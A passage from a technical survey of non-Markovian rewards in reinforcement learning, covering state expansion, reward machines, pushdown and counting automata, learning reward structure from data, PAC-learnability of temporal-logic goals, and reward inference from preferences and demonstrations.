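Thiébaux and colleagues call an expansion minimal if the agent can reach every expanded state and any two expanded states with the same original state give different rewards along at least one feasible continuation. By this definition, the five-state version of the delivery problem is minimal and the six-state version is not.

They also found that the more careful 1996 method does not always produce a minimal expansion, although Bacchus and colleagues had said that it would. This happens when several formulas give the same reward. Suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 if $p$ was true one step ago, and another gives 1 if $q$ was. A history with only $p$ and a history with only $q$ then earn the same reward, but the method labels them differently. In tests with $n$ formulas of this kind, its expansion was larger than the original state space by a factor proportional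 to $n$. Thiébaux and colleagues' alternative never more than tripled the number of states.

The memory a reward needs depends heavily on its type. In one set of tests, rewarding the first time that $n$ conditions held together multiplied the number of states by a constant. Rewarding $n$ events in a fixed order from the start multiplied it by a factor proportional to $n$. For a reward that required all $n$ conditions to have held $n$ steps earlier, the factor was of order $2^n$.

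Finding a small expansion is not always worth the effort. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) consider problems described by true-or-false variables, where even the original states are too many to list. They add variables that track the past. The delivery rule needs one, $t=\ominus c$, which is true at the next step if the agent is at the machine now, or if it is not at the office and $t$ is true now. The translation is fast because it adds at most one variable per temporal operator in the formulas. But the same variables apply in every state, which brings back the sixth state of the delivery problem.

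The 1997 method allows this waste because its output goes to planning algorithms that store policies and values as decision trees, which test a variable only where its value matters. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, but bad weather makes the trip too risky. The best policy never attempts the delivery in bad weather, so in that case its tree doesn't need to test when the order arrived. A translation done before planning has to keep that information, because it must give the right rewards under every policy, including bad ones.

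Thiébaux and colleagues chose a third design, for planners that search forward from a start state and may run out of time before they have seen the whole problem. Their formulas describe the future and include a symbol \$ that means "the agent receives the reward now". In this language the delivery rule is

$$\Box\big(M\rightarrow\bigcirc(\neg O\;\mathsf{U}\;(O\wedge\$))\big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "always", $\bigcirc$ "at the next step" and $\mathsf{U}$ "until". After each visit to the machine, the agent receives a reward at its next visit to the office. As the search moves forward, the planner rewrites the formula to show which rewards are still pending. Visiting the machine adds the requirement $\neg O\;\mathsf{U}\;(O\wedge\$)$, passing through the junction leaves it unchanged, and reaching the office removes it. The memory is the list of pending rewards and their conditions.

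The planner can build this expansion one state at a time, but it cannot check in advance which futures the environment allows. It may track a reward for reaching a condition $q$ in ten steps even if $q$ is impossible. Thiébaux and colleagues call the result blind-minimal, meaning that no two of its states would earn the same rewards along every continuation, feasible or not. The language also allows rules that no agent can apply, such as giving a reward now if $p$ is true at the next step.

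Neither of the earlier papers reported an implementation, so Thiébaux and colleagues built all the methods into one system and compared them. The method with added variables was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. The future-looking method did better when the reward depended on a long sequence of events. The crude labelling of 1996 was often ten times slower than the careful labelling, even with the merging step at the end.

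### Reward machines

The future-looking formula for the delivery rule takes only two forms as the agent moves, one with a reward owed and one without, and the current form serves as the memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets the designer write such a memory directly, as a finite-state machine that also outputs the rewards.

The definition starts from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of events that the agent can detect, such as "coffee" and "office". A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ gives the set of events that happen in each transition of the environment. A simple reward machine consists of

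- a finite set of machine states $U$, with an initial state $u_0$
- a set $F$ of terminal states, which may be empty
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state when the events $\sigma$ happen in machine state $u$
- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives the reward for that step.

In a general reward machine, each machine state supplies a Markovian reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ instead of one number for each set of events. A designer can then include, for example, a small penalty for the energy a robot uses. An ordinary Markovian reward is a general reward machine with a single state.

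The delivery problem needs two machine states, $u_0$ for "no coffee" and $u_1$ for "coffee":

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Office | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Office | $u_0$ | 1 |

If neither event happens, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0.

Running the machine alongside the environment gives a new MDP, called the product, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. The agent moves from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ with probability

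$$P'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s'))\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and receives $\delta_r(u,L(s,a,s'))$. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and gives no more reward. Three locations and two machine states make six pairs, but the agent can reach only four of them, which are the four states of the first section.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original problem with the reward machine. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP can therefore solve the original problem by running on the product. Q-learning failed when it used locations alone, but on the product it converges to the policy with value 2.36.

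Reward machines can also express some rules that the temporal logic of the past cannot. Thiébaux and colleagues note that this logic cannot express a reward for every even-numbered step in an unbroken run of $p$. It also cannot express a rule that rewards the delivery agent only for every second cup, because that depends on whether a count is odd or even. A reward machine can express this rule with four states, one for each combination of coffee or no coffee and an odd or even number of earlier deliveries.

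More than one machine can represent the same reward function. As *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, two machines can give the same rewards in every history that the environment allows and differ on sequences of events that can never happen. In the delivery problem, the agent can't reach the office on two consecutive steps, so a machine can assign any reward to that sequence. Being free to choose the rewards for impossible sequences can allow a smaller machine.

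An agent designed for ordinary MDPs can work unchanged with a reward machine, as long as the state it receives includes $u$. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of giving history-dependent goals to such agents. One way to do this is the product, which requires the designer to supply the extra state as well as the reward. For example, the extra bit that solved the milk task is the state of a two-state machine.

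### How a learner can use the machine

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box and learn about rewards by trial and error. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone had to program the function, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. They describe three ways an agent that can read its reward machine may learn faster than one that treats the product as an ordinary MDP.

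One is to learn from what would have happened in other machine states. Suppose the delivery agent turns right without coffee and reaches the office for a reward of 0. The machine state has no effect on how the agent moves, so the same step with coffee would also have led to the office, and the machine shows that it would have earned 1. The agent can therefore learn from two experiences instead of one:

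$$(J,u_0)\xrightarrow{\text{right}}(O,u_0),\;\text{reward }0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(J,u_1)\xrightarrow{\text{right}}(O,u_0),\;\text{reward }1$$

where $J$ is the junction and $O$ the office. It learns the value of delivering coffee before it has ever delivered any. In general, each real step yields one experience for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). With Q-learning it still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, because every invented experience has the probability it would have had in reality.

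In a second, hierarchical method, the agent learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as "get the coffee" or "get the mail", and a higher-level policy that chooses which to pursue. All the lower-level policies can learn from the same experience. The drawback is that each one is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. If a building has two coffee machines, the agent goes to the nearer one even if the other is on the way to the office.

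The reward machine can also supply the "bread crumbs" described in the first section, terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The method finds $\Phi$ by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can trigger any event at will. In one version of the delivery task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for breaking a decoration, and either event ends the task. With $\gamma=0.9$, the machine state without coffee has value 0.9 and the one with coffee has value 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues set $\Phi$ to the negatives of these values, and to 0 once the task is over. The agent then receives an extra 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it, which favours having coffee.

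Breaking a decoration before fetching coffee also brings an extra 0.9, because the task ends and $\Phi$ rises from −0.9 to 0. An agent that wanders forever without coffee collects the same extra amount, since $0.09/(1-0.9)=0.9$. The extra terms add 0.9 to the return of every policy, so they don't favor breaking the decoration, and the best policy stays the best. Early in training, however, an agent sees only the immediate bonus, and the guarantee does not cover how long it will take to learn that the bonus gives no advantage.

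### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the product. They ran each method 60 times in an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without breaking decorations. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. The hierarchical method improved faster at first but settled on slightly worse policies. In a larger world modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron to build a bridge, ordinary Q-learning on the product made almost no progress.

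The largest differences came from a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, it had 1,000 steps to run laps between two markers and earned 1,000 points per lap. By the end of training, CRM completed nine laps on average and the hierarchical method about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each marker and overshot it, while the CRM agent had learned to brake in time. A standard deep learning method that had the machine state but did not use the machine's structure performed no better than random after 30 million steps.

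In a second task, the hierarchical method did better than CRM. The robot had to pass five markers in a row and earned its points only at the last. Experience from one stage was little help in finishing a later one, so CRM helped only a little and unreliably. The hierarchical method gave the robot some reward at every marker, and it reached the end in under 90 steps. The small extra rewards helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but not the hierarchical method, and they made every method worse in one of the continuous worlds.

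Each step of learning also costs more computation, because CRM makes one update for each machine state and the hierarchical method one for each transition between machine states. The average running times were:

| Problem | Ordinary learning on the product | CRM | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
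| Touching coloured balls in order, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

For a physical robot, where each step takes real time and causes wear, needing fewer steps may well justify the extra computing. This is less clear in a fast simulator. All the comparisons also assume that the agent detects every event without error and that the designer has written a correct machine, so they don't address the separate problem of finding the machine from data.

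### Where finite machines stop

A reward machine can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from single events by sequence, choice and repetition. These patterns can describe histories of any length and can express safety rules. Each machine state represents a class of histories, and the machine gives every history in that class the same future rewards if the same events follow.

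A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot collects some number of parcels and then earns a reward when it has delivered exactly that many. If the robot can collect anywhere from 0 to $n$ parcels, there are $n+1$ cases, so a machine with $n$ states must be in the same state for two of them, say 3 parcels and 5, when collection ends. After three deliveries the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although only the robot that collected 3 parcels has finished. Adding states moves the failure to larger numbers but never removes it. Goals that depend on the agent's total reward so far can need the same kind of counting.

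The limit matters less if the numbers are bounded. A robot that can hold at most ten parcels needs only a small counter. In tasks with a fixed maximum length, a finite machine can represent any reward. Discounting also helps, because if $\gamma$ is well below 1, a machine that is correct for the first few hundred steps gives nearly the right return. But a finite machine may still be too large to use.

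### Stacks and counters

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a pile of symbols, and the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. The next machine state, the reward and the change to the stack depend on the current machine state, the latest event and the top symbol. Such a machine can check properly nested patterns of any length, including equal numbers of two events.

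Their main example is a maze in which an agent must find a treasure and then leave by exactly the route it took in. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, it compares each move with the top symbol. If the top symbol is "left", the agent must go right, and the machine then removes the symbol. An empty stack at the exit means the agent has retraced every step.

The product's state now includes the whole stack. With four directions, there are $4^{20}$ possible stacks after twenty moves, or about a trillion. But even when the reward depends on a long history, the agent may need very little of it to choose the best action. On the way out, the top symbol alone determines the next move. Varricchione and colleagues therefore distinguish policies that use the entire stack from policies that use only its top $k$ symbols.

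They give a test for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough. One solves the problem with the full stack, up to some maximum height, and then checks whether all states with the same location, machine state and top $k$ symbols have the same value and the same optimal actions. The test is stricter than necessary, because a shared optimal action would be enough. For example, two agents in the same place in the maze with the same top symbol may have different distances left to walk. With discounting, their values then differ even though their best move is the same.

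That difference in value also affects learning. Majeed and Hutter's condition for Q-learning to find the true values requires histories with the same state to have the same values, so it doesn't cover an agent that sees only the top of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues expect that, of the agents they tested, only the one that sees the full stack is certain to reach an optimal policy eventually.

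In practice, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack did much better than the agent that saw the full stack. It learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while the other agent learned it only in the 5 by 5 maze, apparently because it had too many states to explore.

Counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, also get past the finite limit, by adding whole-number counters to a reward machine. With two or more counters they can carry out any computation, so they can express more than a machine with one stack. But the agent's policy depends on the counter values, and for some tasks there are exponentially many of them. To remember a route through the maze, a counting machine must encode it as a single number in base four. One learner with such a machine solved only the smallest maze, and another, which also used counterfactual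 experience, solved none. The comparison put counters at some disadvantage, because episodes also had a real-time limit and the counting machine needed very many operations for each move. In a different task, which only required the agent to see one event as many times as another, a counting machine with counterfactual experience did about as well as the stack machine.

Varricchione and colleagues also compared the stack with a learned memory. In a continuous world, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then two others in an order that depended on whether the earlier numbers were odd or even, working backwards from the last. One agent used the pushdown machine and another used a recurrent neural network, which can learn what to remember. On the larger map, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task. That agent had a large advantage because its machine already contained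 the rule that the network had to learn.

A stack can also help an agent handle longer tasks than it has practised. Agents trained on sequences of four deliveries eventually completed sequences of eight consistently, provided they used the hierarchical method.

### Random rewards and unreliable events

The machines so far assign a fixed reward to each transition, whereas a stochastic reward machine assigns a probability distribution over rewards. Suppose each coffee delivery in the office earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. No deterministic machine can reproduce the individual rewards, but one that always gives 0.9 yields the same expected return for every policy. An agent that already knows the machine and is concerned only with expected return can therefore use the averages without loss. The distribution matters more when inferring the machine from observed rewards,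 because a method that expects exact rewards may attribute each missing one to additional hidden memory.

Errors in detecting events are harder to handle. If a sensor reports "coffee" when the cup is empty, the machine moves to $u_1$ and the agent walks to the office without coffee. Averaging the reward does not help, because the agent no longer knows the correct machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues left this problem open in 2020. Formally, it is the partially observed case from the previous section.

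## Can the needed memory be learned from data?

In the previous section, a designer wrote down how the reward depends on the past, but sometimes nobody can. An agent may receive rewards without knowing which earlier events they depend on, or the rule may exist only in the minds of people who watch the agent and say which behaviour they prefer. The learner then has to learn what to remember as well as which policy to follow.

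### Finding a reward machine by experiment

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) considers an agent that knows the transition probabilities and can detect events such as "coffee" and "office", but does not know the reward machine. The agent can return to the start at any time, so it can try different continuations of the same history.

Their method uses L\*, an algorithm for learning finite automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner asks two kinds of question. A membership query asks which rewards follow a given sequence of events. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, requests a sequence on which it fails. The answers go into a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. In the delivery problem, leaving out the steps at the junction, the table is:

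| Events so far | Reward if coffee comes next | Reward if the office comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Office | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee, office | 0 | 0 |

Histories with identical rows share a machine state. There are only two different rows, so the proposed machine has two states. It is the same machine the designer wrote by hand in the previous section.

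The table covers only the continuations the learner has tried. Suppose the agent earns a reward only for every second cup. Every entry is then 0, so the proposed machine has a single state and never gives a reward. The learner discovers the mistake only if it tries coffee, office, coffee, office. It then adds this counterexample to the table and splits the state. With a teacher who answers both kinds of question, the number of queries L\* needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct machine and the length of the longest counterexample.

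An agent in an MDP has no such teacher, so to answer a membership query it has to make the sequence happen. If its best plan succeeds with probability $\alpha$, it needs $1/\alpha$ attempts on average. It will get an answer with probability one, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees one. If the sequence is impossible, any answer is acceptable.

Rather than make an equivalence query, the agent follows the best policy for the proposed machine until an observed reward contradicts the machine. If that policy's expected return is below a chosen threshold, the agent instead runs tests designed to expose errors in the machine. The threshold matters in the second-cup example because a machine that never gives a reward provides no reason to fetch coffee.

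Rens and Raskin implemented a simpler version that does not guarantee an optimal policy. In their main test, the agent had to find a treasure map, buy equipment or hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it. It learned the correct machine in every trial, after an average of 244 to 341 attempts at membership queries. It then earned 1,459 points in 2,000 actions when 5 per cent of its moves failed, and 495 when 25 per cent failed. Random actions earned about −1,800. The scores show that the machine was useful, but the 2,000 actions exclude those spent on queries, so the scores do not reflect how many actions learning took.

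### Noisy rewards

An agent can also look for the smallest machine that reproduces all the rewards it has received. Noisy rewards can make this search add memory that the task doesn't need. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the agent has to pick up equipment, find ore and take it to market, and the same sequence of events may earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next.

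Corazza and colleagues assume the agent knows a limit $\epsilon_c$ on how far a reward can be from its mean. They look for the smallest machine whose predicted mean $\mu$ satisfies $|r-\mu|\le\epsilon_c$ for every recorded reward $r$. When a new reward violates this condition, the agent first tries to adjust the means without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, a constraint solver looks for a new machine with one state, then two, and so on. The agent then re-estimates the means from all compatible records. With continued exploration, this process converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards and to an optimal policy.

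The guarantee requires that noise does not hide the differences between rewards. If the ranges of two rewards fit inside one interval of width $2\epsilon_c$, they must have the same mean. One of the previous section's examples breaks this condition, because a coffee delivery earns 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so $\epsilon_c$ is 0.5. A single-state machine that predicts 0 at the coffee machine and 0.5 at the office is within 0.5 of every reward, whether or not the agent has coffee, so the search would stop at this machine and never find the needed memory.

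Corazza and colleagues tested the method on mining and on a farming task, with ten runs each. A method designed for exact rewards timed out on both because it kept looking for larger machines. Another method replayed each conflicting trajectory several times and averaged the rewards. It was slower on mining and got stuck on farming, where the same trajectory rarely occurs twice. The new method learned the optimal policy in both tasks. All three did equally well without noise.

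### When more data does not help

Sometimes the learner has only records of how another agent behaved. Suppose that agent always alternated between the coffee machine and the office, and earned 1 at every visit to the office. The records fit both a rule that rewards only visits with coffee and a rule that rewards every visit. More records of the same behaviour cannot distinguish the two rules, even though the agent has visited every location and both states of the correct reward machine. The learner needs a record of an agent reaching the office without coffee.

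Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove the general result and check it in Lean 4. Let $L_M(h)$ be the probability that model $M$ gives to the observations and rewards in history $h$, given the actions. If two models agree on every history that the recorded policy can produce, then for prior weights $w$ and $w'$,

$$\frac{w\,L_M(h)}{w'\,L_{M'}(h)}=\frac{w}{w'}$$

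A learner that starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so after a million records.

Murjani and Patel also give a fast test for this problem. It runs the two models side by side, follows every pair of machine states that the policy can reach, and checks whether the models' predictions differ on any action the policy takes there. If they never differ, the records can't separate the models. If the designer allows more actions, the same search finds the shortest experiment that would separate the models. The running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of state pairs, actions and observations. This version assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. The alternating agent violates this assumption, so the search must also track that agent's memory.

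The test agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried. An earlier method for learning from fixed records assumes that the records can distinguish the states of the true model. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and that adding the experiment the search suggested made it hold in all three.

Those environments were so small that random exploration worked about as well as the designed experiment. But in a corridor where the agent needed eight correct actions in a row, five designed trajectories gave evidence of about 1,000 to 1 for the true model, while five random ones gave almost none. The test compares two models specified in advance, and nobody has yet extended it to every machine a learner might consider.

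### Neural networks as memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in it. It needs no list of events and no explicit machine, but it may not learn to store the right information. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compared five kinds of recurrent network in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error. Each wrong step sent it back to the start, so it had to remember the path it had found so far. The success rates, averaged over ten runs, were:

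| Network | Reward at the goal only | With a bonus for exploring | With a reward for progress, no bonus | With a penalty for wrong steps, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0 |

The penalty doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that has learned the path never incurs it. But during training, all five networks learned to stay on known safe squares and never reached the goal.

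No network was best at every task. RetNet did well on the path task but always failed to repeat a list of ten symbols in reverse order, which GRU and LSTM did about 90 per cent of the time. In a third task, the agent had to remember one object and later choose between two corridors. GRU, LSTM and RetNet did no better than chance without the exploration bonus, but succeeded 91 to 98 per cent of the time with it.

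The path task also shows that a correct reward machine may not contain all the memory an agent needs. A one-state machine can describe the reward there, since reaching the visible goal always earns 1. But the agent needs memory because it can't see the path, and a method that looks only for the smallest machine that explains the rewards would not find that memory.

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) combines a network with a machine that the designer supplies. The agent knows, for example, that it must visit a pickaxe, a door and a patch of lava in any order, but doesn't know what these look like in an image. The network estimates the probability of each symbol, and the machine turns these estimates into a probability for each of its states. The network learns by predicting the rewards. In grid worlds, this agent scored higher than a recurrent network that learned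 from rewards alone, and in several settings came close to an agent that could recognise the symbols from the start.

The rewards had to rise with each completed stage, because a single reward at the end gives too little information about which symbol was which. Even then, some confusions are impossible to detect. If the agent mixes up the pickaxe and the door, a task that allows any order gives the same rewards. The mistake is harmless there, but not in a later task that requires the pickaxe first. Umili and colleagues found an average of 27 undetectable renamings of the symbols in their simpler tasks, out of 3,125 possible, and 6 in tasks that also included things to avoid.

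### How much experience is enough?

Learning takes fewer samples if the agent can observe the machine's state, for example because a monitor reports whether the agent has coffee. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) study this case in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, QR-Max, has to learn how the environment and the machine change state, but it does not have to discover the hidden memory.

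Like CRM in the previous section, QR-Max uses the fact that the machine state doesn't affect how the agent moves, so it learns each movement once instead of separately for every machine state. With 100 locations, four actions, ten machine states and 39 samples for each estimate, learning on the product needs $100\times10\times4\times39=156{,}000$ samples. QR-Max needs $100\times4\times39=15{,}600$ for the environment and at most 1,000 for the machine, because a deterministic machine needs only one observation per machine state and location. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-Max's policy is more than $\epsilon$ below optimal on only a polynomial number of steps.

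They compared QR-Max with R-Max, an older algorithm that explores by assuming high rewards for whatever it hasn't yet tried, and with QRM, a form of Q-learning that knows the reward machine. The average number of steps to reach an optimal policy over ten runs was:

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, machine known | R-Max on the product | QRM, machine known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid, three errands in order | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
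| Office with obstacles | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze with good and ordinary coffee | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

In the maze, the good coffee earned 1,000 times as much reward as the ordinary coffee but was farther away, and the QRM agent spent most of its training delivering ordinary coffee.

QR-Max's guarantee depends on discounting, which makes the distant future matter little. Goals in temporal logic often have no deadline. For these, the agent maximises the probability that its infinite trajectory satisfies a formula, such as "eventually deliver coffee" or "never enter the fire". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when such goals are PAC-learnable. A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal with probability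 at least $1-\delta$, using a number of samples polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

A formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. For example, "deliver coffee within twenty steps" is PAC-learnable, but "eventually deliver coffee" is not.

The proof uses two environments that differ in one respect. In the first, action $a_1$ leads to the goal with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ leads to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always picks the right action reaches the goal eventually, however small $p$ is, and one that always picks the wrong action never does. Until it sees a move to the goal or the trap, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$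 in both environments, it needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.1$, that is 16 samples if $p=0.1$, but 1,609 if $p=0.001$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No number of samples is enough for every $p$.

Discounting removes the problem because it makes a slow success worth little. With $\gamma=0.9$, $p=0.001$ and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the right action has a value of only $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))\approx0.0099$, so an agent that only has to be within 0.01 of optimal can choose either action. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this idea to objectives whose value an algorithm can approximate to any required accuracy from a long enough initial part of the trajectory.

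Researchers can also restore the guarantee by assuming more about the environment. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) attributes the impossibility mainly to not knowing the smallest non-zero transition probability. An agent that knows a lower bound on this probability can calculate how long to keep sampling. Limits on the mixing time (how soon the process settles into its long-run behaviour) or on the expected distance to the goal serve a similar purpose.

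Without such knowledge, an agent can still learn the right policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) does this by using reward machines to turn temporal-logic goals into average-reward problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works directly with the probability of reaching a goal. At stage $k$, its algorithm assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least $1/2^k$, and sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to $1/2^k$. Eventually the assumption is correct and the permitted error falls below the gap between optimal and suboptimal policies. Because the permitted chances of failure have a finite sum, with probability one the algorithm fails only finitely often and, from some stage on, produces only optimal policies.

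But the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a related limit on verification. Even for a fixed policy, no algorithm can learn a particular standard kind of proof that the policy reaches its target with probability one if the algorithm's sample size depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the permitted chance of failure.

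### Rewards inferred from people

When a reward exists only in people's judgement, a common method is to show them pairs of short recordings and ask which they prefer. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that each recording's appeal is a sum of Markovian rewards:

$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

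A learner chooses $r$ to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible and then trains an agent on $r$, assuming people's preferences stay fixed.

The delivery problem shows how this can fail. Suppose each recording starts at the junction without coffee and contains two round trips, each to either the coffee machine (L) or the office (R). Someone who wants coffee delivered prefers LR to both LL and RR. If the two trips have total rewards $r_L$ and $r_R$, the first preference requires $r_R>r_L$ and the second requires $r_L>r_R$. With equally many comparisons of each kind, the best fit is $r_L=r_R$. The model then predicts every judgement no better than a coin flip, and the agent has no reason to prefer one trip to the other. Collecting more judgements or discounting the second trip doesn't resolve this conflict.

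Joseph Early and colleagues dropped the Markov assumption in 2022 by treating the task as multiple-instance learning, in which only a whole collection of items has a label. Here the collection is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is the total reward. A recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps predicts a reward for each step and is trained so that these rewards add up to the label. The agent can then use the network's memory as part of its state. Without that memory, the agent would have the same difficulty as the delivery agent that sees only its location.

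Preference Transformer (Changyeon Kim and colleagues, 2023) learns from comparisons and drops a second assumption, that every step counts equally. It replaces the sum in the formula with $\sum_t w_t\,r(h_t,a_t)$, where $h_t$ is the recording up to step $t$ and $w_t$ is a learned weight. In tests with real human judgements, agents trained this way solved control tasks on which the Markovian model did badly. The weights depend on the entire recording, so an agent can't compute them while it is acting.

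The problem with LR does not arise for most reward models for language models, because they give a single score to the complete answer.

Demonstrations also provide information about what people want, and inverse reinforcement learning uses them to look for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. A standard version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If rewards depend only on location, it looks for a reward under which the learner visits each place as often as the expert does. A delivery expert alternates between the machine and the office, so the learner can match these visit frequencies by choosing between the two at random. Choosing at random earns 1.07, as calculated in an earlier section, while the expert earns 2.36.

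In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first use the demonstrations to search for a reward-free machine that makes the expert's next event as predictable as possible. In the delivery problem, a one-state machine allows either event after the junction, but a machine that remembers the last event allows only one. They then apply the maximum-entropy method to pairs of observations and machine states, with a separate reward function for each machine state.

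In an office grid test, the new method and two standard methods all learned to reach a single location, but only the new method learned the four tasks that required memory: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four places in order. The demonstrations were optimal, and the learner knew the environment and could detect the relevant events, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would learn from imperfect human experts.

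Demonstrations also cannot always determine the reward. A reward of 1 for each delivery makes the alternating expert optimal, but so does a reward of ½ for picking up coffee when the agent has none and ½ for delivering it. The second rule rewards an agent for picking up coffee even if it never delivers it. A single comparison of LL with RR can separate the two rules, because LL and RR are equally good under the first rule but LL is better under the second.

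## What if the goal is not a sum of rewards?

Extra memory can turn a history-dependent reward into a Markovian one, but the agent still maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Some goals are not expected sums. An investor may prefer steady gains to a higher average, a laboratory may care only about the best material it finds, and a security robot may have to divide its time evenly between two buildings.

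Skalse and Abate study when an ordinary Markovian reward can replace such a goal. They keep the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and require the reward to rank policies in the same order as the goal. Matching only the best policy is often easier, but training in a complex environment rarely finds it, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

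### Combining several objectives

Suppose an agent has $k$ Markovian rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R_i$. The designer chooses a rule that combines these returns into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum with fixed weights does too:

$$R(s,a)=w_1R_1(s,a)+\dots+w_kR_k(s,a)$$

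The proof again uses the linearity of a policy's value in its discounted visit counts. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the designer's rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal values. The value is therefore a linear function of the counts and can change only when some $J_i$ changes, so it must be a weighted sum of the $J_i$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

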